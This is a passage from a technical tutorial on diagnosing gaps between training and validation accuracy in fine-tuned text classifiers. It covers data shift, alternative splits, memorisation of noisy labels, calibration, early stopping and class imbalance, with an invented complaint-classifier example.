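Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, handle this problem with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts can be added. For the complaint classifier, a full average would also include orders in which the new product category comes earlier, and the developer would need recall for each class on the new messages to calculate those. Zhang and colleagues point out that averaging still requires assumptions, because different changes in how the data arise can produce the same drop.

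The two orders give different figures because they measure overfitting on different mixes of messages. Overfitting lowers accuracy by 6 points on the usual mix, where a tenth of messages are complaints, and by 22 points on the mix where half are. The difference is so large because recall for complaints falls from 90% on training messages to 48% on held-out ones. The model therefore missed about half of all new complaints even before the proportions changed. A developer who reported only "6 points of overfitting and 20 of label shift" might overlook this and conclude that the model was mostly fine and the validation set was unusual. Reporting recall for each class alongside the breakdown of the gap avoids this misreading.

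The recall of 48% comes from only 100 complaints, so its margin of error is about 10 points either way. The 20 points attributed to class proportions are therefore uncertain by about 4 points. Cross-validation would give a better estimate, but it would require six training runs if the company divided its 6,000 messages into six equal parts and trained a model with each part held out in turn. All 600 complaints would then have a prediction from a model that had not trained on them, and the margin of error for recall would shrink to about 4 points.

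Among dozens of product categories, a few small ones will have low accuracy by chance, and a developer who singles them out after seeing the results will overstate their share of the gap. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes a framework for tracing a drop in performance to subgroups, which requires an expert to set the smallest subgroup and the smallest effect of interest in advance.

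### What different splits can reveal

A random split measures how well the model does on new texts that resemble the training texts in every respect, including their authors, dates and sources. Other splits remove one of these similarities. If the developer also trains a model on a random split with the same number of training examples, the difference in held-out accuracy estimates how much the model benefited from that similarity. If the training sets differ in size, part of the difference in accuracy may come from that instead.

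Splitting by author or document keeps everything from one person, conversation or report in the same set, either training or validation. If validation accuracy is clearly lower than with a random split, the model has probably learned details such as a customer's habitual phrases or the facts of one long dispute. This matters if the classifier will mostly handle messages from new customers. If the same customers keep writing, the random split may be closer to actual use.

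Splitting by date puts the older texts in training and the newer ones in the held-out set. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* recommends this for systems that will run on future data. For example, a model trained on data up to January 5th should be tested on data from January 6th onwards. Results should be a little worse on the later data but not "radically worse". Over time, new products and events can appear, and annotation rules and class proportions can change, so a drop in accuracy on later texts still needs to be broken down by class and category.

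Google also divides the drop in a running system's performance into three parts: from training data to held-out data, from held-out data to the next day's data, and from the next day's data to live use. The last should be zero, since the same model should give the same answer to the same example. If it isn't, the likely cause is an engineering error of the kind that rescoring the training examples can uncover.

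Splitting by source means holding out a whole website, channel or dataset. This split most closely matches the case where the validation data came from a different source than the training data, but a single held-out source may be unusually easy or hard. Leave-one-source-out testing holds out each source in turn.

These splits show how much accuracy falls, but not which part of the model causes the fall. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) test this in image classifiers by keeping the model's layers fixed and fitting a new classification head to labelled examples from the new source. If even the best new head does badly, the layers below it don't separate the classes in that source. If the new head does well, the layers provide the information needed, but the old head doesn't use it well. The same test would work on a text classifier,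 provided the developer scores the new head on examples that weren't used to fit it.

### Training a second classifier to tell the two sets apart

To find out whether the texts themselves have changed, a developer can train a second classifier to predict which set a text came from. If nothing has shifted, this classifier can do no better than chance, a principle that *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) uses. *Classification of Stress via Ambulatory ECG and GSR Data* (2022) describes the steps for heart and skin measurements. Training examples are relabeled 1 and test examples 0. The examples are then mixed, and 80% are used to train the second classifier and the other 20% to test it.

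With 1,000 texts from each set, the final test has 400 texts, so an accuracy between about 45% and 55% is consistent with chance. A bag-of-words classifier is a sensible first choice because the developer can see which words it weights most heavily. These words might be product names, or something trivial such as a signature that one mail program adds.

For the complaint classifier, this test would find a difference even without the new products, because complaints make up half of the validation messages and a tenth of the training messages. A second classifier that assigned every complaint to the validation set and every other message to the training set would correctly place 90% of the training messages and 50% of the validation messages, or 70% overall. To remove this effect, the developer can run the test within each class, comparing training complaints only with validation complaints.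 If the second classifier then recognised only the new product category, which makes up a fifth of the validation complaints, it would score 60%. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides similar formal tests, with separate ones for changes in the texts, the labels, the texts within each class and the labels given the text.

A high score from the second classifier does not show that the change in the data did any harm. *Failing Loudly* (2018) treats detecting a shift, finding the examples responsible and judging whether it is harmful as separate goals. Galstyan and colleagues point out that one classifier can still work on all sources even when they are easy to tell apart. A low score does not rule out a harmful change either, because the second classifier never sees the original labels. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the extreme case in which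 all the "cat" and "dog" labels are swapped while the pictures stay the same, which no test on the pictures alone could detect.

The second classifier's probabilities have another use. Zhang and colleagues turn such probabilities into weights, which make the old data resemble the new. If the two sets are equally large, the weight of a text x is

w(x) = p(validation | x) / p(training | x)

A held-out message that has a 0.8 probability of coming from the validation set gets a weight of 4, and one with a probability of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25. The weighted accuracy on the matched held-out set estimates how the model would do if only the mix of texts changed and each text kept its label. If this estimate is close to the validation accuracy, the changed mix is enough to explain the shift. The method fails for kinds of text that the training pool lacks, so no weighting of the old messages could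 reproduce the 50% accuracy on the new products.

### A gap built in by design

Some developers make the training and validation sets differ on purpose. For the support-chat system with about 250 classes, Tsymbalov also fine-tuned Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, to classify customers' messages. Tsymbalov used 50,000 training messages, divided roughly equally among the classes, and 20,000 validation messages in the proportions in which customers send them. If all 250 classes were present, each had about 200 training messages. A class that accounts for one customer message in 5,000 would have about four validation messages.

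With balanced training data and validation data in real proportions, training and validation accuracy would differ even without overfitting, unless recall happened to be equal across classes. Validation accuracy could be lower or, if the most common requests are also the easiest, higher. Both choices are still reasonable, because balancing can help with rare classes and validating on real proportions shows how the system will do in use. Tsymbalov reports neither accuracy, so the size of the gap is unknown.

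On a separate benchmark, the share of the model's answers that were right fell from 40.6% after one epoch to 34.6% after two, while the share of messages it declined to classify fell from 33% to 27%. Overfitting in the second epoch could explain this. So could the balanced training data, if they made "unknown", the label for unclassifiable messages, much rarer than it is in practice. Measuring accuracy after each epoch on a held-out set with the same balance as the training data would have helped to decide between the two. If that accuracy also fell, it would point to overfitting, and if it held steady or rose, it would point to the class proportions. Developers whose training and validation data already differ in class proportions can correct for this without collecting new data.

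### From a pattern of accuracies to a likely cause

The first four rows below are examples that Ng invented for an image classifier, with his error rates converted to accuracies. They assume that people could label nearly every example correctly. The other rows use invented figures for a text classifier. Each pattern suggests which cause to check first, but more than one can be present.

| Training | Matched held-out | Validation | Further sign | Likely cause |
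|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 95% | | Overfitting |
| 99% | 98.5% | 90% | | A change in the data |
| 90% | 89% | 88% | | The model has not fitted its training data well enough |
| 90% | 89% | 80% | | Poor fit and a change in the data |
| 99% | 93% | 73% | Recall for each class is the same on the held-out and validation sets | Different class proportions |
| 99% | 93% | 88% | Recall falls in one category and holds elsewhere | A new or changed category |
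| 99% | 93% | 75% | Recall falls in most classes, and a second classifier easily tells the sets apart within each class | A new source or style of writing |
| 99% | 93% | 75% | Recall falls, but a second classifier does no better than chance | Different labelling rules, or a fault in the validation labels |
| 99% | 98% | 70% | Many held-out texts have near-copies in the training set | Overfitting that the copies hide |
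| 99% | 93% | 97% | | An easier mix of validation texts, or copies of training texts among them |
| 52% | 51% | 50% | Two equally common classes, and a training loss stuck near 0.69 | A failed training run |

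## How a model comes to fit every training example, and when that does harm

The invented complaint classifier labels 99% of its training messages correctly and 93% of the matched held-out messages. The difference comes from memorised messages, which the model gets right only because it trained on them. Their number can be estimated from recall. The model finds 48% of held-out complaints, so without training on them it would have found about 240 of the 500 training complaints. It finds 450, so about 210 are memorised. The same calculation gives 90 memorised messages among the 4,500 others. The total of about 300 is 6% of the training set, and 70% of these memorised messages are complaints.

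Memorisation accounts for the gap between training and validation accuracy, but the model would not necessarily classify new messages more accurately if it had memorised fewer of its training messages.

### Why a model can fit any labels

A large model can fit its training examples even when there is nothing to learn from them. In a classic demonstration from image classification, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary networks on randomly labeled photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Inception, a network with about 1.6 million weights, matched 100% of the random training labels, but its test accuracy was 9.8%, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network scored 100% in training and 85.8% on the test set. On ImageNet, a network matched 95.2% of about a million random labels from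 1,000 classes.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples described by d numbers each. The first d weights turn each example into a single number, which orders the examples along a line. The network has one hidden unit per example, and each unit switches on just before its own example, so it affects only that example and later ones. Going along the line, one can choose each unit's output weight so that its example comes out right, without changing the outputs for earlier ones. The n switching points and n output weights make up the other 2n. For 5,000 texts described by 768 numbers each, this takes 10,768 weights, far fewer than BERT's 110 million.

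According to the older account of overfitting, a model does well on new examples because it is too simple to fit noise. The random-label experiment is a problem for this account because, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, a model that simple would have had a high training error on random labels. The same network, trained in the same way, had a gap of 90 points on random labels and 14 on true ones, so the size of the model can't determine the gap. The result also means that a training accuracy of 99% is very weak evidence about anything else.

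### General patterns first, exceptions later

Fine-tuned language models usually fit real patterns before they fit exceptions, and the training procedure suggests why. Each example raises the score of its labelled class in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the model's current probability for that class. Suppose the model can't yet tell 50 similar training texts apart, and annotators labelled 45 as complaints and 5, by mistake, as other messages. When the model gives "complaint" a probability of 0.5, the 45 push its score up by 45 × 0.5 = 22.5 and the 5 push it down by 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The probability rises until the two pushes balance at 0.9, where 45 × 0.1 = 5 × 0.9.

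By then the model correctly labels all 50 texts as complaints. To reduce the loss further, it has to learn details that set the five apart, such as a customer's name or an odd phrase, which takes more passes through the data. Pretraining probably strengthens the effect, because the model starts with similar vectors for texts of similar meaning.

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) followed BERT through this process in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*. They trained it to mark names in news articles, which is a word-tagging task rather than classification of whole texts. They randomly corrupted up to half of the training labels and found three phases of training.

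| Phase | Training score | Validation score | Words with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | Rises quickly | Rises quickly | The model mostly predicts the true label |
| Settling | Flat | Flat | The model still predicts the true label |
| Memorisation | Rises again | Falls | The model learns the wrong labels bit by bit |

The settling phase lasted several epochs and was shorter when more labels were wrong. With 30% of the labels wrong, validation performance in this phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. When no labels were wrong, validation performance did not fall, however long training continued. RoBERTa and DeBERTa went through the same phases. A BERT model trained from random weights had no settling phase, which suggests that pretraining causes it.

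Experiments on arithmetic give mixed support for this order. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), some training examples had wrong answers, such as 7143 instead of 5485 for 3012 + 2473. The models first learned to answer nearly all of these sums correctly, although they had never trained on the correct answers, and memorised the wrong ones later. At the end of training, they still answered almost all validation sums correctly. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that models fitted wrong labels before correct ones when every update used the whole training set. Fine-tuning normally uses small batches, so this exception may not matter much for text classifiers.

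Real annotation errors are a more serious exception. *NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) also used word tagging. It compared six sets of real mistakes, made by experts, crowd workers, automatic methods and a language model, with random mistakes that mixed up the same labels equally often. Training on the random mistakes again began with a stage in which the model's answers agreed better with the true labels than with the wrong ones. The model fitted the real mistakes from the first epoch, with no such stage. Expert mistakes in 5.5% of the labels lowered F1 from 94.0 to 89.8, while a similar share of random mistakes lowered it only to 93.7.

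This is probably because real mistakes follow patterns. An annotator who marks "Swiss" as a place once will probably do so again. If annotators had mislabelled 45 of the 50 similar texts above, the model would have learned the mistake as the general pattern and the correct labels as exceptions.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, found something similar in text classification. They fine-tuned a classifier based on ModernBERT on 2,818 short messages, such as support requests, that a language model had written and labelled. Its accuracy on 1,065 further messages was 86.9%. Replacing 10% of the training labels at random made no detectable difference, while replacing 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and replacing 40% lowered it by 8.7. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points when they instead replaced 20% of the labels with the answer that the model most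 easily confused with the right one. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

A high share of wrong labels does more damage when there are only two classes, because labels that are wrong 50% of the time contain no information. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), GPT-2's accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell from 91.3% to 90.7% with 20% of the labels flipped, and to 75.5% with 40%. Qwen2's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 90.7% and then to 57.7%. Llama-2's results were erratic, and it scored higher with 30% of the labels flipped than with none.

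### Whether longer training does harm

Mosbach and colleagues recommend training until the loss is almost zero. They compared 450 BERT models fine-tuned on RTE with different seeds and settings, and found that validation accuracy did not fall even at a training loss of 0.00001, where the model typically gives the correct class a probability of 99.999%. They conclude that overfitting is not an issue in fine-tuning.

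This claim is based on a test of whether further training lowers accuracy on new examples, which it didn't. The gap was still over 30 points, because the paper's recommended recipe averaged 67.3% on the development set and training accuracy at such a low loss must be close to 100%. But if training accuracy goes from 80% to 100% while validation accuracy stays at 67%, the gap grows from 13 to 33 points and the model is no worse on new texts.

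Khan and Misri's results agree. When they trained on 143 messages for 54 epochs instead of the usual 4, accuracy on new messages rose from 74.3% to 76.2%, an increase small enough to be chance. Training on 564 messages for 20 epochs instead of 4 gave the same small increase.

Tänzer and colleagues found that memorising wrong labels can lower validation accuracy. Much of the apparent disagreement about long training therefore comes from differences in the data. Long training looks fairly safe for accuracy when nearly all the labels are right and the new texts resemble the training texts.

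Fitting every training example may be less safe when the model will be used on texts from other sources. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. They compared the copies saved after epochs 3 and 10 on problems similar to the training data (in-distribution) and problems from other collections (out-of-distribution).

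| Measure | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in-distribution (GSM8K) | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy, GSM8K with a harmless sentence added | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Accuracy, six out-of-distribution sets | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.145 | 0.204 |

Meanwhile perplexity on GSM8K became about 4.5 times as high. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the loss rose by about 1.5 per token. Ruan and colleagues use the term over-memorisation for this state, in which the model has memorised its training data to excess but test accuracy remains good. They also found it easier to tell from the later copy whether a given example had been in the training data, with the AUC of a simple loss-based test rising from 0.585 to 0.722. This is a privacy risk if the examples are customers' messages.

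It is unclear how much of this applies to text classification. A mathematics problem has many valid solutions, and perplexity depends only on the probability the model assigns to the one in the dataset. In classification there are usually no equally valid answers to suppress, because a text usually has one correct label. The out-of-distribution drop also varied across the six sets. About half of the average drop came from one set, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%, and accuracy rose on another. Still, the drop is a good reason to test the model on texts from other sources before training for many epochs, since in-distribution accuracy did not reveal it.

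### How validation loss can rise while accuracy holds

Validation loss can rise while accuracy stays the same or even improves, so a rising loss does not prove that training has gone on too long. Suppose the complaint classifier labels 930 of its 1,000 held-out messages correctly. The whole example is invented, including the probabilities below.

| | Early epoch | Late epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class, 930 right answers | 0.90 | 0.99 |
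| Probability of the correct class, 70 wrong answers | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Total loss from right answers | 930 × 0.105 = 98 | 930 × 0.010 = 9 |
| Total loss from wrong answers | 70 × 1.204 = 84 | 70 × 4.605 = 322 |
| Mean loss | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy | 93% | 93% |

The loss rises by about 80% even though no answer has changed. One wrong answer that gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 adds as much to the loss as 44 right answers that give it 0.90. If 10 of the 70 errors had been corrected by the late epoch, accuracy would have risen to 94% and the loss would still be 0.29.

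*Switchcraft* (2026) reports this pattern in a DistilBERT classifier trained with 20 seeds. Validation loss was lowest at epochs 4 and 5, averaging 0.303, and then rose, while F1 kept improving slightly and levelled off at about 0.91 from epoch 7 on. *Learning from few examples* (2022) reports the same pattern on images of the retina and gives the same explanation, that confident errors add more to the loss than new correct answers remove.

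*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a second way this pattern can arise, in pretraining. A model with 1 billion weights was trained on the same text 64 times. Its validation loss rose, but on multiple-choice tests it favored the right options over the wrong ones by a growing margin, and accuracy depends only on that margin.

In the late epoch of the example, the model gives each of its answers a probability of 99%, but only 93% are right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model with this kind of poor calibration can lower its loss. For example, a model that is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time can do so by being less confident. Here, dividing the scores by a temperature of about 1.8 lowers every probability to 93% and the loss to 0.25.

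That is still above 0.18. The early model was less confident in its wrong answers (0.70) than in its right ones (0.90). The late model is equally confident in both, and no temperature can restore the difference. This loss matters if the company sends doubtful messages to a person to check, but not if it uses only the labels.

Studies of longer training regularly find worse calibration. In Khan and Misri's study, calibration error rose from 6.7% to 20.6% when they trained on 143 messages for 54 epochs instead of 4. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that calibration was best early in training for two image classifiers and for Llama3-8B on multiple-choice questions, and that later epochs added little accuracy.

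### Testing for harmful memorisation

The basic tool is a plot of loss and accuracy after every epoch, measured on the training set and on a random sample from the same pool. This sample is separate from the matched held-out set.

| Curves after the first few epochs | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy still rises on both sets | Training has stopped too early |
| Training accuracy rises, and accuracy on the slice stays flat | Memorisation that has not yet lowered accuracy on similar texts |
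| Loss on the slice rises, and accuracy stays flat or rises | Growing overconfidence |
| Accuracy on the slice falls by more than chance would explain | Harmful memorisation, often of wrong labels |

*Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022) lists common misreadings of such curves, including the belief that a model is overfitting if its training loss is zero or its validation loss is unstable or constant. It also lists judging overfitting by accuracy as a mistake. That seems too strict for a classifier whose users care about accuracy, but it is a good reason to plot the loss as well.

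Shuffling the training labels and training again shows how much the model can memorise in the usual number of epochs. If it reaches 99% accuracy on the shuffled labels, it could have reached 99% on the real ones by memorising every example. If it does only a little better than guessing, most of its accuracy on the real labels probably comes from patterns that many texts share.

A different question is whether more examples would close the gap. To find out, the developer trains on growing parts of the training set and tests each model on the same held-out examples. Khan and Misri's results look like this:

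| Training messages | Updates | Accuracy on new messages |
|---|---|---|
| 143 | 12 | 74.3% |
| 281 | 16 | 74.6% |
| 564 | 32 | 79.8% |
| 987 | 56 | 82.7% |
| 1,413 | 80 | 84.8% |
| 2,108 | 120 | 87.0% |
| 2,818 | 160 | 86.9% |

With a fixed number of epochs, smaller sets get fewer updates, so part of the rise in accuracy could come from longer training. The 54-epoch run gave 143 messages as many updates as the full set but closed only 15% of the gap to the full set's accuracy, so most of the rise is probably due to the extra messages. Small steps in the curve mean little, because two runs with different seeds on the same 564 messages differed by 2.3 points. Extrapolating is also risky. Khan and Misri's fitted curve levels off at 99.9%, which can't be right, since a second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels.

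Auditing high-loss examples can reveal wrong labels. Tänzer and colleagues recorded each training example's loss after four epochs and split the examples into two groups at the threshold that made the losses within each group most alike. With 10% of the labels wrong, 92% of the words in the high-loss group were mislabeled, and the group contained 96% of all mislabeled words. Across noise levels from 10% to 50%, the F1 score for detecting wrong labels was between 94% and 98%. The word that BERT learned and then forgot most often in the original data was a "The" that annotators had marked as part of a place name.

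These figures are for random errors. A model that fits real errors from the first epoch will have a low loss on many of them, so the audit will miss them. It is safer to divide the training set into parts, as in cross-validation, and take each example's loss from a model that did not train on it. This also identifies the memorised examples, which a model gets right only if it has trained on them.

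Examples with high losses are worth reading before deleting, since rare and difficult texts have high losses too. For the complaint classifier, the 50 training complaints it still gets wrong would be a good place to start. An audit of validation errors may also show that labels are a minor problem. Khan and Misri's classifier got 40% of the disputed test messages wrong and 12% of the others, but disputed messages were so rare that they made up only about a tenth of its errors.

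### Early stopping, regularisation and more data

Early stopping ends training when the validation result has not improved for a set number of epochs, and keeps the best copy of the model. It can prevent only the harm that later epochs would do. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested an ideal version by using correct test labels to pick the best epoch. Averaged over the clean training set and the six with real mistakes, F1 rose only from 77.2 to 77.8. Training only on the correctly labelled sentences gave 86.0. These results are for word tagging, but they fit the general point that early stopping can't help much with errors the model learns first.

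Whether to monitor loss or accuracy depends on what the classifier is for. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared the options on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets, and none was best on all of them. When they ran training to the end and then chose a saved copy of the model, choosing by the target measure, such as accuracy or macro-F1, was often as good as choosing by loss or better. When they also used that measure to decide when to stop, it could do worse, probably because accuracy on a small validation set changes in jumps and can stay flat for several epochs before it improves.

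With LoRA, Ruan and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy on in-distribution and out-of-distribution problems. The checkpoint with the best validation perplexity, from epoch 2, scored 51.7% on in-distribution problems and 70.6% on out-of-distribution ones. The checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, from epoch 9, scored 53.0% and 67.9%. With PiSSA, another fine-tuning method, the earlier checkpoint had no advantage on either kind of problem. Ruan and colleagues suggest training for one to four epochs, or choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy among those whose perplexity is not too high.

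For a text classifier, it makes sense to run all the planned epochs, save a checkpoint after each, and choose the one that scores best on the metric that matters in use. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) did this with BERT classifiers that detect stigmatising texts about stuttering. Validation loss began to rise after the early epochs, so the study trained each model for up to 20 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best validation macro-F1.

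Lower learning rates mostly delay memorisation. In Ruan and colleagues' experiments, a rate ten times lower kept perplexity low for 10 epochs, but after 20 epochs perplexity had risen to about the level reached with the higher rate. Mosbach and colleagues also recommend a low rate, but to prevent failed runs.

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every update, so that only weights that reduce the loss stay large. In Zhang and colleagues' image experiments, it changed test accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.6 points, while training accuracy stayed at 99.8% or more. Training on randomly cropped versions of the photographs helped more, raising test accuracy by 3 to 4 points. In fine-tuning, weight decay probably does even less at the usual settings. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay of 0.01, each update shrinks each weight by 0.0000002 of its value, which adds up to about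 0.02% over 940 updates. Such a small change is unlikely to stop a model from memorising its training examples.

The evidence for more data and better labels is stronger. Khan and Misri estimate that going from 1,200 to 2,400 training messages raised accuracy by about 2.5 points, and that another 2 points would take twice the full set. Correcting labels can help more. When a fifth of the labels were swapped for easily confused ones, training on 2,818 messages gave 79.4% accuracy, about the same as training on 564 messages with clean labels (79.8%). Deleting the mislabeled messages would have left about 2,270 clean ones, enough for roughly 87%. When the label errors were random instead, training on the full set was as effective as training on between 987 and 1,413 clean messages.

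The kind of examples added also matters. Most of the messages the complaint classifier memorised are complaints, but 500 more messages in the usual proportions would include only about 50 complaints.

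## Label imbalance

Label imbalance means that some classes occur much more often than others. In the invented complaint classifier's training data, nine out of ten messages are not complaints. Recall for complaints falls from 90% on the training messages to 48% on the matched held-out set, while recall for other messages falls only from 100% to 98%.

When labels are imbalanced, overall accuracy can be high even if the model classifies a rare class poorly. Imbalance can also make the model overfit the rare class more than the common one. And if the class proportions differ between training and validation, accuracy changes even though the model is the same. These problems need different remedies, and a classifier can have all of them at once.

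### Three effects on the gap

Accuracy mostly reflects the common classes. The complaint classifier's held-out accuracy is 93%, but answering "other" every time would score 90%. From the training messages to the held-out ones, accuracy drops by 6 points, while macro-F1 drops by 20, from 0.97 to 0.77. Balanced accuracy, the average of the classes' recalls, falls from 95% to 73%. Henning, Beluch and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance*, found no standard measure for imbalanced data and suggest recording results for every class. This is good advice because a single average can't show which class is failing.

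The larger drop in recall for complaints comes from overfitting. The model has memorised about 42% of its training complaints but only 2% of the other messages. When a class has few examples, the training data covers less of the variety within it, and the model can rely on a handful of features that new examples lack. Dablain, Jacobson and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data*, looked for this in image classifiers by training the same network on balanced and imbalanced versions of the same data. Predictions of rare classes depended on fewer internal features, with higher values. The researchers suggest that when a test image does not produce such high values, the network predicts a common class instead. A text classifier might similarly recognise complaints only by a few angry phrases and miss polite complaints.

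The effect of class proportions is simple arithmetic. If the share of complaints changes from p to q and both recalls stay the same, accuracy changes by

(q − p) × (recall for complaints − recall for others)

With the held-out recalls, the change in accuracy is 0.4 × (48% − 98%), or −20 points. If the two recalls were equal, changing the class proportions would not affect accuracy.

### How many examples a class needs

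Tänzer and colleagues also measured how many examples of a class BERT needs in word tagging. They removed sentences containing a chosen class, such as place names, until a set number remained. On news text, BERT needed at least 25 examples to begin predicting the class, and its score levelled off at around 100. On biomedical text, the minimum was almost 50 and the score levelled off later. With fewer sentences, the training score for the class stayed about the same while the validation score fell, as expected from overfitting.

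These numbers are at best a rough guide for classifying whole texts. The variety within a class matters as well as its size. On a third dataset, where the test names do not appear in the training set, BERT reached an F1 of only 44%. The complaint classifier was trained on 500 complaints, well above both thresholds, but still misses half of new complaints.

A developer can test whether more complaints would help by training with 125, 250 and 500 of them and keeping the other messages the same. AUC on the held-out set is a better measure than recall here, because a model trained on fewer complaints gives complaints lower probabilities, which lowers recall even if the model ranks the messages just as well.

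AUC also helps explain low recall. If AUC is high on held-out messages, the cut-off is probably the problem. If AUC is close to 1 on training messages but much lower on held-out messages, the model has not learned to recognise new complaints, and moving the cut-off would mostly exchange missed complaints for false alarms.

### Correcting for a change in class proportions

When only the class proportions have changed, a developer can correct the model's probabilities without training again. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text x is a complaint are

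p(complaint | x) / p(other | x) = [p(x | complaint) / p(x | other)] × [p(complaint) / p(other)]

The first factor on the right describes how well the text fits each class. Under label shift, only the second factor changes. It is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, with 10% complaints and 1 with 50% complaints, so going from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds for every text by nine. This adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds.

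| Probability at 10% complaints | Log-odds | Log-odds plus 2.2 | Probability at 50% complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.94 | −0.75 | 0.32 |
| 0.10 | −2.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 2.20 | 0.90 |

The adjustment raises a message's complaint probability from 0.20 to 0.69, which makes it a predicted complaint. Lowering the cut-off on the old probabilities from 0.5 to 0.1 gives the same predictions. With more than two classes, the adjustment multiplies each class's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

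The gain depends on how many messages have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, since only their labels change. Suppose the lower cut-off raised recall for complaints from 48% to 80% and lowered recall for other messages from 98% to 90%. With equal numbers of complaints and other messages, accuracy would rise from 73% to 85%. With the usual 10% complaints, it would fall from 93% to 89%. The company should therefore go back to the old cut-off if the old proportions return.

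The correction assumes calibrated probabilities, but a model trained for many epochs is often overconfident. Suppose this model needs a temperature of 1.8, like the overconfident model in the earlier invented example. Without calibration, the correction would raise a message's raw probability of 0.05 to only 0.32. Dividing the message's log-odds by 1.8 first gives −1.64, and adding 2.2 gives 0.56, which is a probability of 0.64. The right cut-off on the raw probabilities would then be about 0.02, not 0.1. The developer should fit the temperature on held-out messages in the old proportions, because the correction starts from those proportions.

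Another option is to choose the cut-off directly on the matched held-out set. Weighting each complaint by 5 and each non-complaint by 5/9 imitates equal proportions, and the best cut-off is the one with the highest weighted accuracy. This method does not require calibrated probabilities, but with only 100 held-out complaints the choice will be imprecise.

Neither method works if the texts within a class have changed. Complaints about a new product may get low probabilities because the model does not recognise them, and adding 2.2 to the log-odds of every message would also make the model label more of the ordinary messages as complaints.

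### Estimating the new proportions from unlabelled texts

A developer with a labelled validation set can count the classes in it. Once the classifier is in use, new messages arrive without labels, and the share it flags as complaints can differ from the true share. On the familiar products in the validation set, the complaint classifier flags 192 of 400 complaints and 8 of 400 other messages. It therefore flags 25% of all the messages, although half are complaints.

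Lipton and colleagues use the classifier's known errors to correct this share. If r is recall for complaints, f the share of other messages wrongly flagged and q the unknown share of complaints, then the share of flagged messages s is

s = r × q + f × (1 − q)

Solving for q gives

q = (s − f) / (r − f)

The matched held-out set gives r = 0.48 and f = 0.02. With s = 0.25, the estimate is 0.23/0.46, or 50%, which is correct. For more than two classes, the method uses the whole confusion matrix to solve the same kind of equation.

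The classifier can be inaccurate or poorly calibrated, as long as its confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, this means the classifier must flag complaints and other messages at different rates. Every class in the new data must also occur in the training data. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true proportions as both datasets grow, and that its error bound is larger when the classifier separates the classes poorly. This is because the two-class formula divides by r − f, so a small difference between the two rates magnifies every error in the measurements.

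The estimate for the complaint classifier is rough because its recall of 48% was measured on only 100 held-out complaints and has a margin of error of about 10 points. The estimate would be 64% if the true recall were 38%, and 41% if it were 58%. Labelling 100 random new messages by hand would give a similarly precise estimate and also show whether the messages had changed.

The method depends on the mix of texts within each class staying the same. Suppose the complaint classifier assigned the label "other" to all 200 messages about the new product category. It would be right about half of them, as in the example, and would flag 200 of the 1,000 validation messages as complaints. The estimate would then be 39% complaints instead of 50%.

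Lipton and colleagues also derive a test for label shift. Under the same assumptions, the shares of the predicted labels change only if the class proportions do, so a developer can compare these shares on old and new texts. If the assumptions might be wrong, a difference means that something has changed, but not necessarily the class proportions.

### Remedies that change the training

A developer can give rare classes more influence during training instead of correcting the probabilities afterwards. In the table, p(y) is a class's share of the training data and p is the model's probability for the correct class.

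| Remedy | Change to training | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Class weights | Multiply each example's loss by a weight, often 1/p(y) | Little effect once the model fits all its training data |
| Oversampling | Repeat examples of rare classes | Can encourage memorisation of the repeated texts |
| Undersampling | Remove examples of common classes | Discards useful examples |
| Focal loss | Multiply each example's loss by (1 − p)^γ | Also emphasises examples with wrong labels |
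| Logit adjustment | Add ln p(y) to each class's score during training only | Can lower precision for rare classes |
| Synthetic examples | Add newly written texts for rare classes | New texts may be unrealistic or too alike |

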